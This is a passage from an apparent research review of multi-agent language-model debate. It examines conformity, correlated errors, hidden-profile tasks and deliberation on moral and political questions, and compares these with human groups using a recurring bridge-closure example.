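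Yao and colleagues varied each agent's personality on an eight-step scale from troublemaker to peacemaker. They recommend mixing troublemakers and peacemakers, but the gains on common-sense questions were small. The best combination raised accuracy by about 0.3 points for two Qwen agents and by 1.1 points for a Qwen agent and a Llama agent. Both figures are probably too high, because they tried dozens of combinations and picked the best afterwards.

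Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) propose a more flexible remedy, *CONSENSAGENT*, which rewrites the agents' prompts during the debate based on how they are interacting. They report that it significantly outperformed single agents and other debate systems on six reasoning benchmarks. Some of the gain may come from the rewritten prompts making the task clearer, rather than from reduced sycophancy. A fair test would give a single agent the same improved prompts.

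Adding a dissenter had the largest effect. When one of the three models in Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment argued for the right answer, the share of questions on which Llama gave in fell from 75.8% to 5.3%. With the messages presented as Llama's own replies, the share fell from 97.8% to 24.5%. A dissenter that gave the right answer without any argument provided 80% to 90% of the benefit, so breaking the unanimity seems to have helped more than the argument did. The remedy also requires the dissenter to be right, which a group can't ensure when it doesn't know the answer.

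New evidence may be a more practical remedy. In 2026 experiments, Pitre and colleagues found that letting agents search for relevant documents cut their failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions requiring several facts. Increasing the group from three to seven agents made no significant difference. An agent working alone would also get some of the benefit of searching, but the result fits Qian's suggestion that agents need different information more than different tones.

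### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these experiments varied the soundness of an argument and the number of its supporters independently, for right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose an agent sees k others supporting an answer, with an argument that is either sound or contains one false step. The two versions would have the same length and style, and the agent would have the means to check them. Let A(k, sound) and A(k, flawed) be the shares of agents that adopt the answer. The effect of the argument's quality is then

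A(k, sound) − A(k, flawed)

and the effect of one more supporter is

A(k + 1, flawed) − A(k, flawed)

In the bridge example, a sound argument for closing would compare the 38% loss with the report's limit of 30%. The flawed version would give the figure for the wrong girder. If agents check the table, one sound argument should move them more than several copies of the flawed one. If they follow the majority, each extra copy should make the flawed argument more persuasive.

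The experiment should use current models on questions they still get wrong, and show only some agents their own first answers. It should also include the request to reconsider, the irrelevant text and a comparison of the group's votes with equal compute. For questions of value, where no answer is known to be right, one agent could introduce a relevant new fact while another restated what the group already knew. If the fact changed more answers than the restatement, that would support Qian's explanation. If neither changed many answers, the agents' original answers would largely decide the outcome, and discussion would add little to a vote.

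## Whether the agents differ enough to correct one another

Before the bridge agents talk, agents 1, 2 and 3 make the same mistake because they all trust the summary. Three votes that rest on one misreading are worth little more than a single vote, and an agent is unlikely to correct a mistake it shares.

### How many independent agents a group is worth

Score each agent 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one over many questions, and let ρ be the correlation between two agents' scores. If ρ is 0, one agent's mistake gives no clue about the other's answer. If ρ is 1, they are always right or wrong together. A group of n agents then has an effective size of

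n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, five agents are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and twenty are equivalent to about 1.9. A group of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent agents, which here is 2.

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) take the formula from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it in 1965 for samples whose members resemble one another. It assumes that every pair of agents has the same correlation, ρ, and the ceiling of 1/ρ holds only if ρ stays constant as the group grows. The formula describes how much the group's average score varies, not how often its vote is right.

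For example, suppose each agent is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 30% of the time on hard ones, and half the questions are of each kind. The agents err independently on any one question, but over the whole set they tend to fail together on the hard half, so ρ is 0.375 and five agents have an effective size of 2. Their vote is right 99% of the time on easy questions but only 16% on hard ones, or 58% overall, slightly worse than a single agent's 60%. As the group grows, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one, which is 50% here. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the correlation among samples of one model to this kind of difference in difficulty.

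The correlation also does not reflect which wrong answer the agents choose, so Nguyen and colleagues measure that separately. If two of five agents are right, the right answer wins the vote when the other three give three different wrong answers, but loses when they all give the same one.

### Copies of one model

Estornell and Liu's *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024) gave an early theoretical account of how shared mistakes survive discussion. In its model, an agent infers an underlying idea from the question and the messages it reads, then answers from that idea. For the bridge, one idea might be that the summary covers the worst girder, and a rival idea that it covers only the typical one. Each message multiplies the odds in favour of the idea it fits. If every message doubles the odds for its side, a three-to-two split doubles the odds of the majority's idea. A twelve-to-eight split among twenty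 agents has the same proportions but multiplies those odds by 16.

Estornell and Liu proved that as the number of copies of one model grows, the chance that another round of debate changes the leading idea falls towards zero. They also proved that average accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. In their theoretical model, agents treat every message as new evidence, even one that repeats an earlier message, but real agents might discount repetition. They improved debate on four benchmarks, with the language models of the time, by passing on only the answers that differed most from one another.

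*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of independence in groups of three copies of the same model, using Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-4-E4B. On questions that had first divided the agents, twelve rounds of debate left the group with an effective size of 1.02 to 1.07. When the agents revised alone for twelve rounds, the effective size was 1.70 to 2.10.

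A group that always ends in agreement has an effective size of 1 however often it is right, so a low effective size isn't a fault in itself. The unanimous mistakes are more worrying. After three rounds of debate, all three agents gave the same wrong answer on 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more questions than after revising alone. The majority's accuracy was still about one point higher than in the initial vote for two of the three models, but a city that treats unanimity as a sign of safety would act on more wrong answers.

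Adding more copies of the same model adds little variety. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran up to thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B and measured how varied their answers were. On difficult MMLU questions, thirty debaters produced about as much variety as 1.2 independent agents, but they had already agreed almost completely before the debate. On difficult arithmetic, the figure was 1.8 after debate and about 6 when agents revised alone. Most of that extra variety came from different wrong answers, since the agents still got the same questions right and wrong. Of the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tested, only mixing model families raised the limit on a group's variety.

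### Another prompt or another model

The easiest way to make copies differ is to give each one a different persona. Ferreira and colleagues tried this with 23 small models, choosing the sets of reasoning personas that differed most. These groups were less accurate than ordinary debate groups with the same model, size and budget. Groups with near-duplicate personas did even worse, so the personas themselves seem to cause the harm, rather than the differences between them. Sampling the same model at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.0, another easy way to add variety, neither raised nor lowered the accuracy of a vote.

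Different models offer more real variety, though less than you would expect from their number. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would match only a third of the time. Errors were more alike when models shared a developer or an architecture, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. A group made up of the most accurate models may therefore make many of the same mistakes.

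*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) offers a less worrying explanation for why models fail together, which is that some questions are just hard. Across 27,842 questions, the median chance-corrected agreement between models was 0.498. After an adjustment for each question's difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018. However, such adjustments infer difficulty from the models' own results, so they would also count a misconception shared by nearly every model as difficulty.

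People who have judged the same material provide a better comparison. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences and compared them with the original human reviewers. Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did. But the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers'. Difficulty alone is a poor explanation for this difference, since the humans had read the same papers. Together, the eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 humans and did not mention 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans had noted.

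When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026). Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models, instructions against conformity and prompts that pointed out missed weaknesses. No remedy both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

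In another test, nine models played the official who decides whether to accept a paper. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers after reading AI reviews, and on 5.8% after reading the human ones. That comparison favours the human reviews because the conference had based its decision on them. The study also uses human judgment as the standard, and problems that only the models noticed do not affect its main count of missed weaknesses.

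### Mixed groups and their best member

Different models can still make usefully different mistakes. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) calculated that an ideal judge who always sided with whichever of two models was right would reduce errors by 18% to 77%, depending on the pair and the task. In actual debates on error-finding tasks, pairs that sought consensus did about as well as the average of their two members. When one model was much stronger than the other, it tended to abandon its correct judgments.

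Other results with small models are just as uneven. In *The Cost of Consensus*, groups that mixed Qwen and Llama scored 33.7% on difficult arithmetic after debate, below both the all-Qwen (58.8%) and all-Llama (39.3%) groups. Groups that mixed Llama and Ministral scored 62.0%, far above both the all-Llama and all-Ministral (20.7%) groups. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed groups of 7B and 8B models only occasionally beat the best group made up of copies of one model. The better results for ReConcile's three models and for mixed panels of judges show that mixing can work, but they don't show that it usually does.

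In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) used stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in some teams. Four models discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. The table gives accuracy on 100 questions from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team discussion | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
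| MMLU-Pro | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44.0% | 51.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61.0% | 63.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, measured against the last column, which requires picking the right model for every question. The teams trailed the best single model by 10.5 points on MATH-500 and by two points or less on the other four benchmarks, where the difference could be chance. They beat the plain vote on all five. A vote gives the weakest model as much weight as the strongest, while discussion at least lets the strongest present its reasoning to the others.

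The failure is clearer in a task where one agent knew more than the others. Teams of four agents, running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini or both, ranked fifteen items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. One agent had NASA's reasoning about every item. The team's ranking had 78.7% more error than that agent's own, and 81.8% more when everyone knew which agent was the expert. Human groups usually match their expert once they know who it is. In one transcript, the expert agent explained that a heating unit was unnecessary because the crew was on the sunlit side and wore suits that controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged the point about temperature and proposed ranking the unit eighth as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse, and so did larger teams.

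### Agents that know different things

A third difference is in what the agents know. In a hidden-profile task, which the psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong answer, and the facts that would correct it are scattered among the members. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis which found that human groups spent far more time discussing what everyone knew than what only one member knew.

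Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents choose where to evacuate. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, which has hotels and supplies, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without privacy, and a mudslide blocks its walking trails. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

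- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which still has a driveway. No agent can work out this answer from its own fact alone.

Discussion has its greatest advantage over a vote in hidden-profile tasks like this one, because the agents' separate answers leave out the decisive facts and counting more of them doesn't help. When agents have all read the same report, their answers already draw on everything in it, and discussion can only improve the reasoning. On this task and two similar ones, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 0.8% of the time before discussion, 23.3% afterwards and 73.3% when one agent had all the facts.

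Li and colleagues then tested 15 models on 65 such tasks. Average accuracy after discussion was 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%, while GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. Discussion helped larger groups less, adding 35 points with three agents but less than one point with seven. Most of the tasks came from a process that kept only those on which separate GPT-4.1 agents failed, so the scores before discussion are low by design, but the scores afterwards are not.

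The agents could use the missing facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 3.7% in ordinary discussion and 92.6% when the program made every agent disclose everything in its first message. A city whose agents each hold part of a file should therefore combine the parts before discussion if it can. Otherwise, a short routine may do almost as well. Li and colleagues had each agent share one or two relevant facts and give one reason the leading option might be wrong, in each of two rounds. The agents then summed up and voted. GPT-4.1's score rose to 80.0%, and two Gemini models also ended above 70%. Prakash's much more elaborate protocol also did best on hidden-profile tasks.

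Prompting an agent to dissent was less dependable. On the three original tasks, prompting one agent in four to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tried to explain when a correct minority can win. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the majority hides its view with probability c. An agent that hides its view also adopts the majority's answer in private with probability a. Open dissent turns wrong agents right at a net rate γ. In each round, a small correct minority then changes in size by a factor of

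1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

so it grows only if c is below γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the threshold is about 0.55. If agents hide dissent 40% of the time, the minority grows by 16% a round. If they hide it 70% of the time, it shrinks by 17%.

Tests on nine models matched the prediction. Discussion helped less the further a group's rate of hidden dissent rose above its threshold, and telling agents to answer honestly made discussion more helpful. But when the researchers forced four models to state their private answers, only GPT-4o mini gained much. The other three, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private.

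Reasoning models dissented more openly, but they also adopted the majority's answer in private more readily, and they tended to share only the clues that supported their own answer. Switching reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. The agents could send only a recommendation and at most one clue per round, so reasoning models might have done better in a freer exchange.

Newer models use a shared channel without being told to, as *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) found with 13 models from five developers. But each agent in that experiment had its own mathematical functions to predict, so it could post a discovery without contradicting a majority.

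## Whether deliberation improves moral and political decisions

Agents can't settle how much ambulance delay is worth accepting for a safer bridge just by pooling what they know. This is a question of value with no known correct answer, so nobody can count how often deliberation corrects wrong answers or subverts right ones. Another standard, from political philosophy, is whether the people affected would agree to the decision after discussing it.

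### Reasoned agreement as a standard

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas developed the best-known version of this idea. In his account, a rule is valid only if everyone it may affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. Such a discussion excludes nobody who has something to contribute, and all participants may question any claim and express their own needs. They mean what they say, and they change their minds only in response to a better argument. Real discussions fall short of this, so any agreement they reach stays open to new objections.

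The standard is attractive because the alternatives do badly on questions of value. Suppose most residents live on the west bank, near the hospital, and closing the bridge would delay ambulances to the east bank. A vote would show that more people want the bridge closed, but it would give east-bank residents no reason to accept the result. An engineer can estimate the risk of collapse but has no special authority on who should bear it. An argument graph still needs someone to score the delay. Under Habermas's standard, west-bank residents have to offer reasons that east-bank residents could accept, and they may have to change their proposal, perhaps by paying for an ambulance station across the river. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) gives a central justification for deliberation: it changes what people want instead of just adding up their existing preferences.

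One objection is that reasonable people may still disagree after hearing every argument. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) draws on Isaiah Berlin, Bernard Williams and John Rawls to argue that real conflicts of value should stay visible. A group that has to agree may settle on wording so vague that it hides the conflict. A defender of Habermas can reply that such an agreement doesn't count, because the arguments didn't produce it. This reply is fair, but it makes the standard hard to apply, because it is much easier to see that a group agreed than to see why it did.

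A further problem with agreement among AI agents is that five agents lose nothing whichever way they decide, whereas the residents' agreement matters because they will live with the result. The agents' agreement could still matter if it predicted what the residents would agree to, or if the residents had authorised the agents to decide for them. But a city wouldn't be entitled to cancel an election even if it could forecast the result perfectly, and Low and Duys acknowledge in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that predicting what someone would prefer falls far short of a mandate to act for them.

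### Three ways to structure the discussion

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a model to resolve conflicts of value. Two copies of Qwen3-14B received opposing aims, such as cutting costs and maximising quality, and discussed a dilemma for up to seven turns. In one dilemma, a hospital has a single ventilator and two critically ill patients. GPT-4o mini checked whether the copies had agreed on a concrete plan, then scored the plan from 0 to 5 for "collective agency", a measure that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. A dialogue that ended without agreement scored 0.

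The training method compares eight dialogues about the same dilemma. A dialogue with score r gets the weight

(r − average score) / standard deviation

and training makes the model more likely to repeat dialogues with positive weights and less likely to repeat those with negative ones. If six dialogues end in plans that score 3 and two end without agreement, the weights are about +0.58 for each agreement and −1.73 for each failure. An honest report that the two aims can't be reconciled gets the same score as pointless bickering, so the model learns to avoid both.

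Anantaprayoon and colleagues report that the trained model resolved conflicts much better than the original and did about as well on collective agency as a model trained without negotiation. But models wrote the dilemmas and judged the results, so the experiment shows only that training can make agents better at reaching agreements that other models rate highly. It does not show that patients or their families would accept those agreements.

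*Dialogical Reasoning Across AI Architectures* (Cox, 2026) used discussion to find objections to Cox's own proposal for aligning AI, which draws on peace studies and treats alignment as a matter of relationships more than control. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o took turns defending and criticising the proposal in six dialogues of twelve messages each. As critics, the models tended to raise different problems. Claude's criticisms were about how to tell real moral development from a simulation of it, Gemini's were about bias and scale, and GPT-4o's were about the computing power needed to consult many people.

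The critics kept some of their objections to the end, and one dialogue produced the view, which neither side had started with, that the proposal might suit current systems better than superintelligent ones. The prompts had called for both, instructing critics not to give up honesty for consensus and, in the last round, to look for common ground. Each model was the critic in only two dialogues, so the differences between models could be due to chance. Claude also assessed the dialogues, and Cox had not yet compared its assessments with those of human experts. The method looks more useful for collecting objections before a decision than for making the decision.

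In *Request for advice* (2024), an independent researcher named Viharo presented Conversational Game Theory, which aims at consensus among people, AI agents or both without voting. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology for public life, describes it as a formal game of messages, replies and tags. Viharo says the game can only end in some kind of "win-win" and that training on it raises agents' benchmark scores, but gives no figures.

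Even if it works as described, a rule that allows only win-win outcomes favours whoever prefers the status quo, because nothing changes until the participants agree. For example, if a bridge stays open until everyone agrees to close it, a single holdout can keep it open indefinitely.

### An agent for each person

Habermolt, the platform that Low and colleagues built, comes closer to giving the agents a mandate. Each user's agent interviews them and records their views in a memory file. The agent can then join public deliberations while the user is away. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a joint statement, and ranks all the proposed statements. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent writes, and the platform then recalculates the result.

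The statement that the platform calls a consensus is the winner of a ranked vote. The Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs, produces a winner however much the agents disagree. When someone adds a statement, the platform places it in the middle of every earlier agent's ranking until that agent next looks at it. Some of the rankings behind a consensus may therefore include statements that the agents have not yet considered.

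When Low and colleagues analysed the platform, it had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. They measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Agents with longer memory files didn't write more distinctive opinions. These results suggest that the agents often repeated the underlying model's default answer on a topic. But only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may already have more distinctive views.

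Users are supposed to guard against this by correcting their agents, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but Low and Duys suspect that people don't check when the outcome doesn't affect their lives. A correction also affects only the agent's future opinions, so a user whose agent has misrepresented them in twenty deliberations has to fix each one separately.

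Low and colleagues also compared the winning statements with those from nine other methods, using two models as judges. The winning statements represented the users well but were vague, and the judges scored them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. A single model that read all the opinions and was told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between representing everyone and being specific. That is plausible, but the judges disagreed about whether the specific statement was less representative. GPT-5.4 mini found it more representative than a plain summary of the opinions in 26% of comparisons, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 87%. Low and colleagues did not ask the users to judge these statements, which could have settled the question.

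Deliberating through agents would lose part of what Habermas valued, even if the agents represented people perfectly. If agents for residents of the east and west banks discover that an ambulance station would satisfy both sides, the residents get a better plan, but they haven't had to listen to each other. Low and Duys also worry that people who send agents may lose the skill of working through disagreements by argument.

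### Debate about social norms

The most encouraging test is in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025), which used about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. For each story, agents judged whether a character had followed the local norm, broken it or done neither. Seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters debated in all 21 possible pairs. Each agent answered, commented on the other's answer and then answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, decided.

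Debate raised the agents' accuracy by 7.05% on average. This appears to be a relative gain, so an agent that scored 70% alone would score about 75% after debate. Performance also became more even across cultural groups.

Letting a model reflect on its own answer raised accuracy by 3.26%, almost half as much as debate did. Stating the relevant norm in the prompt raised it by 39.1%, and every debate included the norm. Gemma 2 27B scored 79.2% working alone, and only two of the 21 debating pairs reached that level, even with Gemma as their judge. Debate made small models better at applying a norm they had been given, but asking the larger model alone would usually have worked better.

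These questions are also about values only in a limited sense. Whether a guest in a given country should take off their shoes is a fact about that country, so answers can be marked right or wrong. The test doesn't cover whether the custom is a good one.

### Moral dilemmas and the loss of nuance

In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues tested five agents on moral dilemmas, which have no answer key. The dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which participants choose who dies when a self-driving car's brakes fail. It collected 40 million decisions from people around the world. The agents, running on Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek Chat, voted privately on 1,000 dilemmas and debated for up to five rounds when they disagreed.

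The measure needs some explanation. For each of nine attributes, such as species or age, researchers calculate how much the attribute changes the chance that someone is spared, averaging over everything else in the scenario. If humans are spared 80% of the time when they compete with animals, and animals 20%, the score for species is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A score of 1 means always saving the humans, and 0 means that species makes no difference. With g for the agents' scores and h for those of the human participants, the distance between them is

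(|g₁ − h₁| + |g₂ − h₂| + … + |g₉ − h₉|) / 9

Debate moved the groups further from human judgments. The average distance from the human scores was 0.209 for the agents' pooled first votes and 0.315 for their decisions after debate. The table shows some of the attributes included in these averages.

| Attribute | Distance of first votes | Distance of group decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | 0.030 | 0.368 |
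| More or fewer people | 0.064 | 0.258 |
| Crossing legally or illegally | 0.758 | 0.995 |
| High or low social status | 0.010 | 0.169 |
| Young or old | 0.341 | 0.280 |
| Male or female | 0.112 | 0.005 |

Todorov and colleagues explain the change as a collapse into simple rules. The five agents' individual scores on species ranged from 0.14 to 1.00 before debate and from 0.95 to 1.00 afterwards. People's preference for humans was strong but not absolute, at about 0.6, while the agents ended up close to "always save humans". Majority pressure seems to have driven much of this, as an agent that started in the minority had about 27 times the odds of changing its vote. Discussion did bring the groups closer to people on age and gender, where the agents had disagreed more at first.

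The headline comparison exaggerates the effect of discussion because it sets individual votes against group decisions. Suppose each of five agents independently votes to save the humans 80% of the time. Their pooled votes give a score of 0.6, but a majority vote would save the humans 94% of the time, for a score of 0.88. The group's decisions would look more extreme even without discussion. Todorov and colleagues don't compare the debate with a majority vote, so it's unclear how much of the rise comes from combining five votes into one.

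A fairer comparison uses each agent's own votes before and after debate. Averaged over the five agents, the distance from human judgments rose from 0.277 to 0.313, a third of the headline increase. Qwen accounts for more than the whole rise. It started much closer to human judgments than the others did, but its distance grew from 0.111 to 0.320. The other four, on average, ended slightly closer to human judgments than they began.

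The result for legal status is also strange. The agents' scores imply that they preferred to save people crossing illegally, the opposite of what human participants chose. This may be a coding error, but reversing the sign would not change the increase in distance.

Some of the exaggeration was probably there before any discussion. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Takemoto in which single models already showed almost absolute preferences on these dilemmas, while people's preferences were more graded.

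### Who speaks first, and how much harm is acceptable

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, took 1,000 messier cases from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose the posts on which commenters disagreed most and had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign the blame.

How readily a model adopts another's verdict can depend on the format of the deliberation. When GPT and Claude answered at the same time, they agreed in the first round on 66.1% of cases. When they took turns, they agreed in the first round on nearly 90% of cases if Claude went first, but only 40% if GPT did. GPT apparently followed Claude's verdicts, while Claude seems to have disagreed with GPT more often after reading its verdict than when answering without seeing it. But when both answered at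 the same time and could then revise, GPT changed its verdict in only 3.1% of cases and Claude in 28.2%.

Speaking order could also affect who got the blame. When all three models took turns with GPT first and Claude last, they cleared the person who had posted in over 70% of cases, but they no longer favored that person when Claude spoke second. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each arrangement once and didn't compare the verdicts with human ones, so it's unclear which order gave better judgments. Either way, the effect makes it harder to justify a decision by the discussion behind it, because a person who gets the blame could reasonably object that another order might have cleared them. Having the models answer at the same time removes this effect, at least from the first round.

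Discussion can also make agents more accepting of direct harm for the greater good. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with pairs and trios of the same model, using GPT-4.1 and five open models. The agents rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to harm someone for the greater good. After six rounds of discussion, all six models gave higher ratings to direct harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, though GPT-4.1 did so only in trios. Across the models, the odds of a higher rating rose by about 80%. Ratings of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person to save others, didn't change significantly.

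Human groups also accept more harm for the greater good than individuals do, and a 2025 study of people attributed this to closer attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues say in their summary that the agents' reasons were different, but their detailed results are mixed. The pattern across all six models resembled the human one, though individual models departed from it in different ways. On a separate questionnaire, five of the six became more willing in groups to use harm as a means to an end. They also report that groups became more impartial between people overall, but in the results for each model, none became significantly more impartial and three became significantly less so.

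The comparison doesn't separate the effect of other agents from that of six rounds of further thought, so single agents given as long to reconsider might have shifted too. It also doesn't show whether the shift is bad. A utilitarian would call it an improvement, while a doctor who has sworn to do no harm might not. The ratings a city gets from one agent may not predict the decisions of a group, even if every member of the group runs on the same model.

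### Facts that drop out of the discussion

Agents may also agree because they have stopped mentioning what made the question difficult. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split 710 ethical disputes and 1,044 news issues into short factual statements and marked those that could change someone's judgment. They gave each agent some of the facts and an initial position, then had groups of agents discuss each case for three rounds.

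In the third round, groups of GPT-4.1 agents that all read one another's messages still mentioned 46.5% of the important facts in the ethical disputes and 32.2% of those in the news issues. Groups of Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 agents still mentioned 77% to 78% in the ethical disputes and 65% to 72% in the news issues. The agents' positions converged much more than those in real online discussions.

The measure counts only what agents repeat in each round, so it may miss a fact from round one that still influences an agent that doesn't mention it again. But residents would probably read only the final statement. If that statement recommends closing the bridge "after weighing all safety concerns" and leaves out the eleven minutes, people on the east bank can't tell that the decision affects them. A program could reduce this risk by keeping a list of the important facts and requiring the final statement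 to address each one.

### Why debate can help with norms and hurt with opinions

These results conflict less than they seem to, because some tests measure whether agents reach the right answer and others measure how closely they reflect a population's views. Suppose discussion moves agents towards the majority view, raising the share who favour closing a bridge from 70% to 95%. If closing is the right answer, accuracy has risen by 25 points. But if the agents were meant to reflect a city where 70% of residents favour closing, they matched it exactly before the discussion and are now 25 points off.

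*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) contrasts the usual machine learning assumption that each question has one true answer with the goal of reproducing the spread of views in a population. Ki and colleagues measured agreement with a stated norm, and Todorov and colleagues measured distance from a spread of human choices. Sachdeva and van Nuenen, like Keshmirian and colleagues, mostly measured how much discussion changed the agents' views, without a target for judging whether the change was an improvement.

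Other findings fit this explanation. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), discussion among small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google improved physical estimates, forecasts and the detection of hidden malicious behaviour, all of which have answers that researchers can score. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel et al., 2026) reports that researchers have tested the proposed remedies for premature agreement only on tasks of this kind. It is therefore unknown whether they would protect a minority's values.

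However, debate can lower accuracy even on ethical questions that have an answer key, as it did on one benchmark in the 2026 experiments by Pitre and colleagues. Moving towards the majority helps only if the majority tends to be right, and Ki and colleagues made this more likely by putting the norm in the prompt. Agents also don't always converge. Qian's agents mostly kept their original choices on political survey questions.

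Matching the spread of public opinion may not be the right goal for a decision. If 70% of residents want a bridge closed, the city still has to either close it or keep it open. Following the majority every time may be reasonable, even though the decisions taken together would look more extreme than public opinion. The spread matters more when agents advise on what residents think, or when a program makes thousands of similar decisions and a minority would lose every one.

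### The missing comparison with people

The main gap in the evidence is that Todorov and colleagues compared agents that had deliberated with people who had not. They acknowledge this and note that nobody has collected Moral Machine decisions from people after discussion. Let H₀ and H₁ be a human group's score before and after discussion, and A₀ and A₁ the same for agents. Their experiment compares A₀ and A₁ with H₀. To find out whether discussion among agents resembles discussion among people, researchers need to compare

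|A₀ − H₁| with |A₁ − H₁|

On species, H₀ is about 0.59, A₀ about 0.62 and A₁ about 0.95. If people reached 0.90 after discussion, the agents' discussion would have reduced their distance from the human result from 0.28 to 0.05. If people stayed at 0.59, it would have increased that distance. Either outcome is possible, since human groups also become more willing to accept harm for the greater good.

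Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared human groups with AI groups on a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. For each of 100 human groups, Shao created one DeepSeek-V4-Flash agent per participant, starting from that person's answer before the discussion. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51.1% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the agent groups, or 95.6% with the model's reasoning mode on.

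The agents' agreement was poor evidence that they were right. When Shao reworded the puzzle so that they couldn't rely on the familiar version, groups in reasoning mode still agreed almost every time, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Much of the agreement in reasoning mode didn't come from discussion. On the original puzzle, 91% of the groups ended with identical answers even when the agents couldn't see one another's messages, presumably because every agent was the same model solving the same puzzle. Researchers studying values would also need to test agents that can't see one another's messages, or they could mistake a model's own opinion for a consensus among the people its agents represent.

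To apply the method to moral and political questions, researchers could recruit people who face a real local decision, such as the two banks' residents, and record their views privately. Some groups would then deliberate in person, while agents based on the same people's first answers deliberated separately. Comparing the results with a plain vote of those first answers would show whether the agents' discussion predicted the human outcome better than no discussion. Several human groups should consider the same question, because their outcomes will differ, and researchers can't expect agents to match one group more closely than another group of residents would.

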